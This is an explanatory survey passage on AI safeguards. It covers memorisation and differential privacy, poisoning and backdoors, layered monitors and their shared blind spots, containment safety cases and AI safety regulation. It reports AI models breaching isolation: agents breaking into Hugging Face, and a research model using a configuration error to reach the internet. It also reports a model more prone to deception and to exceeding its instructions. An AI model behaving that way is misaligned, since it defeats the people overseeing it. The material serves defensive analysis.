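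*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment before training starts. To clean a dataset, it uses a language model to predict, for each example, whether training on many like it would make a model more misaligned. This is a better test than whether the example is harmful in itself, and it might catch the wrong car advice. It would probably miss number lists, which contain nothing to base that prediction on.

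Both methods are less developed than audits or comparison runs, and both score examples individually. In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoor depended on the clean lists as much as the poisoned ones. A tool that ranked examples by how closely they resembled German answers could miss all the clean lists, even though removing them would have prevented the backdoor.

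## Memorised personal data, differential privacy and deletion

A chatbot may reproduce parts of its training data, such as a page of a novel or somebody's phone number. Developers reduce this risk by removing repeated text from the training data and blocking outputs that copy it exactly. Differential privacy puts a mathematically provable limit on this risk.

### What counts as memorisation

As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a model has memorised a training passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check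 whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

A match does not prove memorisation, because a good model can complete a predictable sentence that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the same test with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages too new to be in that data.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from newer passages |
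|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could therefore come from ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, only one of the 5,000 newer passages matched, and it contained older text.

A model can also memorise text that it will almost never write. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of it was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The 68.5% figure matters to a court deciding whether a model's weights contain a copy of the book, while the 12.3% figure matters to a publisher worried about what users will see.

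Commercial safeguards do not always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long stretches of books from four companies' models, though most attempts recovered no more than a tenth of a book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences overall, and notes that a model may have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

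### Personal details, repetition and model size

Email addresses and phone numbers are short, so it is harder to tell whether a model memorised them or guessed them. The addresses a model generates are usually plausible but made up, so *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts only those that appear in the training data. Given 5,000 prompts that named nobody, the open model GPT-J-6B produced 374 different real addresses from an archive of Enron company emails.

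Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are more sceptical. They gave three multilingual models the text just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 560 million, completed 0.23% and 0.03%. But nearly all the successes came when the prompt gave most of the answer away, for instance by including the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such hints, the rate was close to zero in all 32 languages.

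These models learned from general web pages. In an email archive, the same address recurs across many messages, which may explain why GPT-J reproduced so many addresses. To test the effect of repetition directly, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted invented biographies into training data between 0 and 256 times, then trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. When a prompt supplied most of a person's other details, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens got the missing one right almost every time after 16 copies. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name.

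The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorise the same text. Adding more training data raised the number of copies needed, because the same number then made up a smaller share of the total. Models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, so Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early.

### What removing duplicates and blocking copies achieve

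De-duplication software compares the documents in a collection and keeps one from each group of identical or nearly identical ones. This reduces memorisation by removing much of the repetition that causes it. However, the same fact can appear in many documents that look different. If a woman's address appeared in a court judgment, a club newsletter and a planning application, de-duplication would keep all three.

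Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt contained only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at supplying those details after training on reworded versions than on exact copies.

Filters that block exact copies at the output can also let memorised information through. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter perfectly prevented word-for-word reproduction of training text, but the model still revealed memorised information in slightly altered form. Such a filter can stop a chatbot from printing a newspaper article, but a paraphrase that reveals a patient's diagnosis still breaches the patient's privacy.

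### How differential privacy limits one record's effect

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a record in any wording. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

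Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Suppose *S* contains every model that would correctly complete "Maria Keller's phone number is". If Maria's record is not in the data, training might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding her record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions.

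The limit is weaker for outcomes that were already likely. It also applies to the chance of avoiding an outcome. If an outcome has a 20% chance without the record, adding the record can reduce the 80% chance of avoiding it by a factor of 7.4, to about 11%, so the chance of the outcome could be as high as 89%.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the finished model, unless they use the original data again. Unlike a filter or refusal training, it therefore covers every prompt and still holds after people download and alter the weights.

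Developers achieve this by changing how the model learns. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the gradients of the training examples. Private training adds two steps:

1. Clipping limits the overall size of each example's gradient. If the limit is 1 and a gradient has size 5, the software divides every number in it by 5.
2. The software adds up the clipped gradients in a large batch and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights.

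The model can learn a pattern that thousands of examples share because their combined contributions are much larger than the noise, but a single example's contribution is small enough for the noise to hide.

VaultGemma, an open Google model with 1 billion parameters, shows how large the batches must be. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each of 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In total, training processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the dataset.

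### Why the unit of protection matters

The definition protects one record, which the developer can define as a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. If a person's details appear in several protected records, the values of ε for those records add up. The table shows how Maria's one-in-a-million chance changes, starting from ε = 2 for each record.

| Records with her details | ε for her | Largest factor | Limit on the chance of disclosure |
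|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | Practically none |

The allowance δ grows too. VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one record, but almost 1% for ten. With a limit this weak, the theorem no longer rules out the model revealing Maria's number, though that doesn't mean it will.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and counted repeated sequences as separate records. It could include the same document up to seven times, though the limit for most sources was fewer than three. If Maria's number appeared in one document that Google used seven times, ε for her would be 14 and the factor would be about 1.2 million.

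In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that in practice the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. They consider protection for each user a better choice where it is clear whose data is whose. A company training on its customers' messages could group them by account, but a developer training on web pages would first have to find every page about the same person.

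Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. It took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. It found no matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model it tested, all trained without differential privacy, had memorised some text. The test supports the theorem but covers only one way of extracting training data.

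### What VaultGemma gave up

Clipping and noise also make it harder for a model to learn facts that are rare but not private. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles from their titles, and used software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The last row of the table gives their results for science articles, and the other rows give Google's results.

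| Measure | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Claims supported by the Wikipedia article | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them. But Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap in supported claims between VaultGemma and Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters.

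VaultGemma got about the same share of claims right as GPT-2, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on these Wikipedia science articles and GPT-2's training data ended before they were written.

Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the noise, which spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared 15 times in total during training. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 900 times, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even after 900 appearances. VaultGemma's much larger batches make the noise less damaging, so these counts do not apply to it. A hospital that used private training to protect its patients would still have to check the model's summaries for accuracy.

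Since VaultGemma, no developer appears to have released a larger language model trained with differential privacy from the start. In June 2026 a Google talk, Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma as its example and concentrated on private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Google's technical report warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal details from ordinary pretraining.

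### What the theorem does not cover

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour safe. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn to write malicious software if thousands of records show how. It can also infer facts about people whose data it wasn't trained on. For example, if it learns from many records that a certain drug treats only one disease, it can infer a patient's diagnosis from a prescription.

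The theorem gives little protection against data poisoning either. It limits the effect of one poisoned record, but Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor. With ε = 2 for each record, the limit for 250 records is ε = 500, which is too loose to rule out any effect on the model.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company can remove the record from its dataset, but the trained model stays the same. Exact deletion means training a new model from scratch without the record. The new weights then contain nothing from the record, provided that the company also found every other copy. For a leading model, this would mean repeating all of pretraining, which a company could hardly do for each request. It could collect requests and leave those records out of its next model, but the old model would keep what it had learned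 from them until the company withdrew it.

Differentially private training makes deleting a single record less urgent. At ε = 2, a model trained with the record can differ from one trained without it only within the stated limit. As with disclosure, this helps little if the person's details appear in ten records.

Approximate methods change the existing weights instead, but as the unlearning experiments showed, the information may remain hidden in the model. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) describes reliable evaluation of these methods as an open research question. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a Google test for whether two sets of observations come from different sources. An auditor could use it to compare an altered model's outputs with those of a model trained without the record.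 A difference would mean that the deletion was incomplete, but finding none would not prove that it was complete. *Machine unlearning* (Nachez) reports that Google had not yet validated the test on large language models.

### What data-protection authorities require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data corrected or erased, and California has a similar law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the GDPR applies to AI models. Varytimidou notes in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that the Board accepts "legitimate interest" as a possible legal basis for training, so developers do not always need consent.

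The European Data Protection Board holds that a model is not automatically anonymous just because it consists only of numbers. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, authorities must decide case by case, partly by assessing how likely it is that someone could extract personal data. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that a model trained unlawfully can still be used lawfully if the company then makes it truly anonymous.

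According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, if the model is not anonymous, an authority that finds the training unlawful can impose fines, temporarily limit processing, and have part or all of the dataset erased. It can also order the company to retrain the model. These powers are discretionary, so the opinion does not require a company to retrain whenever someone asks for erasure.

The opinion sets no maximum memorisation rate or value of ε. A developer who wants an authority to treat a model as anonymous could submit extraction tests, but these can miss memorised data. The developer could also submit a differential privacy guarantee, and the authority would then need to know how many protected records concern the same person.

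## Combining safeguards and the role of the organisation

Every safeguard described so far misses something, so developers combine several and hope that one will catch what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. It works best when the safeguards fail on different attempts at misuse, but AI filters often fail on the same ones. Measures that don't depend on judging text, such as identity checks and fast repairs, can cover some of the attempts that all the filters miss.

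### The arithmetic of layers

If layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed on the same occasions.

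Suppose that 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share. The combined miss rate is then at least 2%, or 20 times the independent figure, however well the layers handle everything else. If each layer still misses 10% overall, it misses about 8.2% of the other attempts, and the combined miss rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.00%. A much less accurate layer that missed half of all attempts, but did so independently of the others, would reduce it to about 1.03%.

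In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often real layers fail together. The test used 1,119 actions an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
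| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge therefore halved the misses instead of cutting them by 90%. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern layer's miss rate, under a stricter definition of a miss, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

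Yang found no sign that the patterns and the judges fail together, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently. The data also included no attempts to defeat the layers, and an attacker who knows the patterns can word an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases that mostly fell outside the subjects they were designed to cover.

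Each added safeguard can increase false alarms, because any one layer can block a request. False alarms add up in the same way across several companies' watermark detectors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a combination of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they had predicted from each safeguard's separate results.

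### Why safeguards share weaknesses

Models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

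A disguised request that gets past an assistant could also get past a filter built from the same base model. Input and output filters trained on the same written policy can also share its gaps. If the policy omits a dangerous subject, the developer will train both filters to allow it.

Some cases are hard for every judge. Yang estimated that such cases explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the measure of difficulty, and concluded that the data were not enough to determine the share.

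Attackers make weaknesses shared between safeguards more serious. An attacker who discovers one will use it every time, so a weakness that affects 2% of attempts in a test could affect nearly all of that attacker's attempts. Developers therefore benefit from layers that use different information, such as who is asking and what they have asked before.

### What account controls add

The Frontier Model Forum includes user verification and tiered access among the common ways to limit misuse. These measures help when honest and dishonest requests have the same wording. If a company has checked a vaccine researcher's identity and employer, it can give her looser filters than it gives the public. But the check doesn't reveal her intentions, and somebody could steal her account.

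Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can make in a given period. Testers of Anthropic's newest filter system sent 198,000 queries and found one high-risk failure. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need more than six months to send that many, but 100 accounts would need two days. A rate limit therefore works much better if the company also makes it hard to open many accounts.

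Bans stop people from trying again after a block. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's attempts succeed and the filter flags the rest. With 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account at the third flag, the chance falls to about 3%. But a researcher whose harmless questions trigger the filter 1% of the time would also lose her account, after 300 questions on average. A person should therefore review the flagged exchanges before the company bans anyone.

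Reviewing usage patterns can reveal misuse that no single exchange shows. A company can look for someone who splits a forbidden question across several conversations, or for many accounts that send nearly identical requests. To do this, the company has to keep records and connect them, which a filter that starts afresh with every conversation cannot do.

These controls take away some of users' privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and a company that stores those conversations with verified names creates a valuable target for thieves. Its staff may also read conversations that a filter flags by mistake. The company can reduce the risk by keeping only flagged exchanges or deleting logs after a month, but it may then miss an attacker who spreads a project over a year. Identity checks also exclude people without suitable documents and may deter people who have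 good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

### Finding and repairing faults

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which gives someone who finds a jailbreak a reason not to publish or sell it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to locate a weak component. Combined tests can reveal faults in how components interact, such as the delay that let Anthropic's 2025 system release more text after its classifier had flagged an answer.

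A jailbreak report helps only if the company acts on it, and fixing jailbreaks quickly can matter more than making them harder to find. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the company needs 10 days to fix it. A working jailbreak exists for 10 days out of every 40, or 25% of the time. If jailbreaks took twice as long to find, this would fall to 10 days out of 70, or 14%. If the company instead fixed each one within a day, it would fall to 1 day out of 31, or about 3%. However, a hurried fix can cause new false alarms, as it did for programmers when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5.

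In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and watches for problems before admitting more people. If 1,000 early users cause no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a million users would cause about 3,000 incidents, so a trial without incidents cannot rule out rare misuse. Early users may also be more trustworthy than the public. But if something goes wrong during the trial, fewer people have access and the company can withdraw the model.

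All these controls depend on keeping the weights secret, which companies can do by encrypting them, limiting staff access and monitoring large data transfers.

### The same model, hosted and downloaded

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own servers and later publishes the weights. The download changes each safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
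|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The developer can check every exchange | The user can switch them off |
| Identity checks, rate limits and bans | Apply to every account | Do not apply, because a copy needs no account |
| Review of usage patterns | The developer can compare conversations and accounts | The developer receives no records |
| Bug bounties and repair | A repair can reach everyone at once | Reports help with future versions, but old copies remain |
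| Protection of the weights | Keeps the other controls in force | Has no further purpose for this model |
| Staged release | The developer can pause or reverse it | The developer cannot recall the copies |
| Watermarks and signed metadata | The developer's software can add them | The user can leave them out; a watermark trained into the weights can fade |
| Refusal training | Remains under the developer's control | Comes with the download, but further training can undo it |
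| Data filtering | Keeps a subject out of the weights | Still keeps it out until someone trains it back in |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the weights reveal about a training record | The same limit still holds |

Data filtering still works after a model is downloaded because it shaped the model's weights during training, so there is no separate program for a user to remove. O'Brien and colleagues found it harder to undo than other safeguards. But harmful effects of training also persist, so if poisoned data has planted a backdoor, every downloaded copy contains it.

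Hosting does not suit every user. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patients' questions away from the developer and add its own filters and account rules. These safeguards protect the hospital's service but do not restrict someone who downloads the same model at home. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

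### Harm from steps that each look acceptable

Filters check individual exchanges, but an AI agent can cause harm through many actions that each look acceptable. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent shortens how long the company keeps backups, moves the main database to a cheaper server, and deletes the old copy. Each step is routine, but if the move damaged the data and the older backups have expired, the company has lost its records, even though no message contained anything a filter would block.

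Each safeguard in Yang's test received only the text of one action, so even a perfect score would not have covered this case. To catch it, a monitor has to follow the whole task and check what earlier steps did. Developers can also restrict which files and networks an agent can reach, so that fewer mistakes have serious consequences.

Restrictions can also fail. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

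### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical two-stage process. The company first tests whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether to continue.

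In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also promises such safeguards during development. OpenAI first applied the Critical rating for cybersecurity in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

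A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software must already provide such arguments, which puts the burden of proof on them. A developer whose tests found no problem must also explain why those tests would have found one if there were one.

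OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for three stages, which are research, employee use and release to outside users. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

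Arranged as a safety case, OpenAI's account of the research stage might support the claim that a model in training will not cause serious harm outside the company:

1. The model cannot easily get out. It trains without live internet access, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape.
2. Staff will find out if it does. Monitors track all activity by the most capable research models, alert security staff and automatically pause the work if a model reaches the internet.
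3. Staff can stop it. Software can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and also halts output from the most capable ones if the control system becomes unavailable.

Setting out the argument makes its weak points easier to see. Models that test the barriers may share blind spots with the models behind them. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction rather than when the trouble starts, and software can do a lot in that time. In September 2026, monitors caught a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which is evidence that the monitoring worked but the isolation failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and does not claim that the isolated environments are impossible to breach.

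A review matters only if it can stop a model's release. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

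### What state laws require

Three American states now impose duties on developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements:

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
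| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose models.

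If a company's framework promises two weeks of red-teaming before every release, anyone can read the promise, but only someone with access to staff and records can confirm that the company kept it. California's law also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, but regulators still have to learn of the breach, which is why whistleblower protection matters. Even full compliance would not establish that two weeks is long enough.

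Outside assessors can check more than a published document shows. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI arranged this voluntarily, whereas Illinois will make audits compulsory. If an audit checked only whether a company followed its own framework, the company that had promised least would pass most easily.
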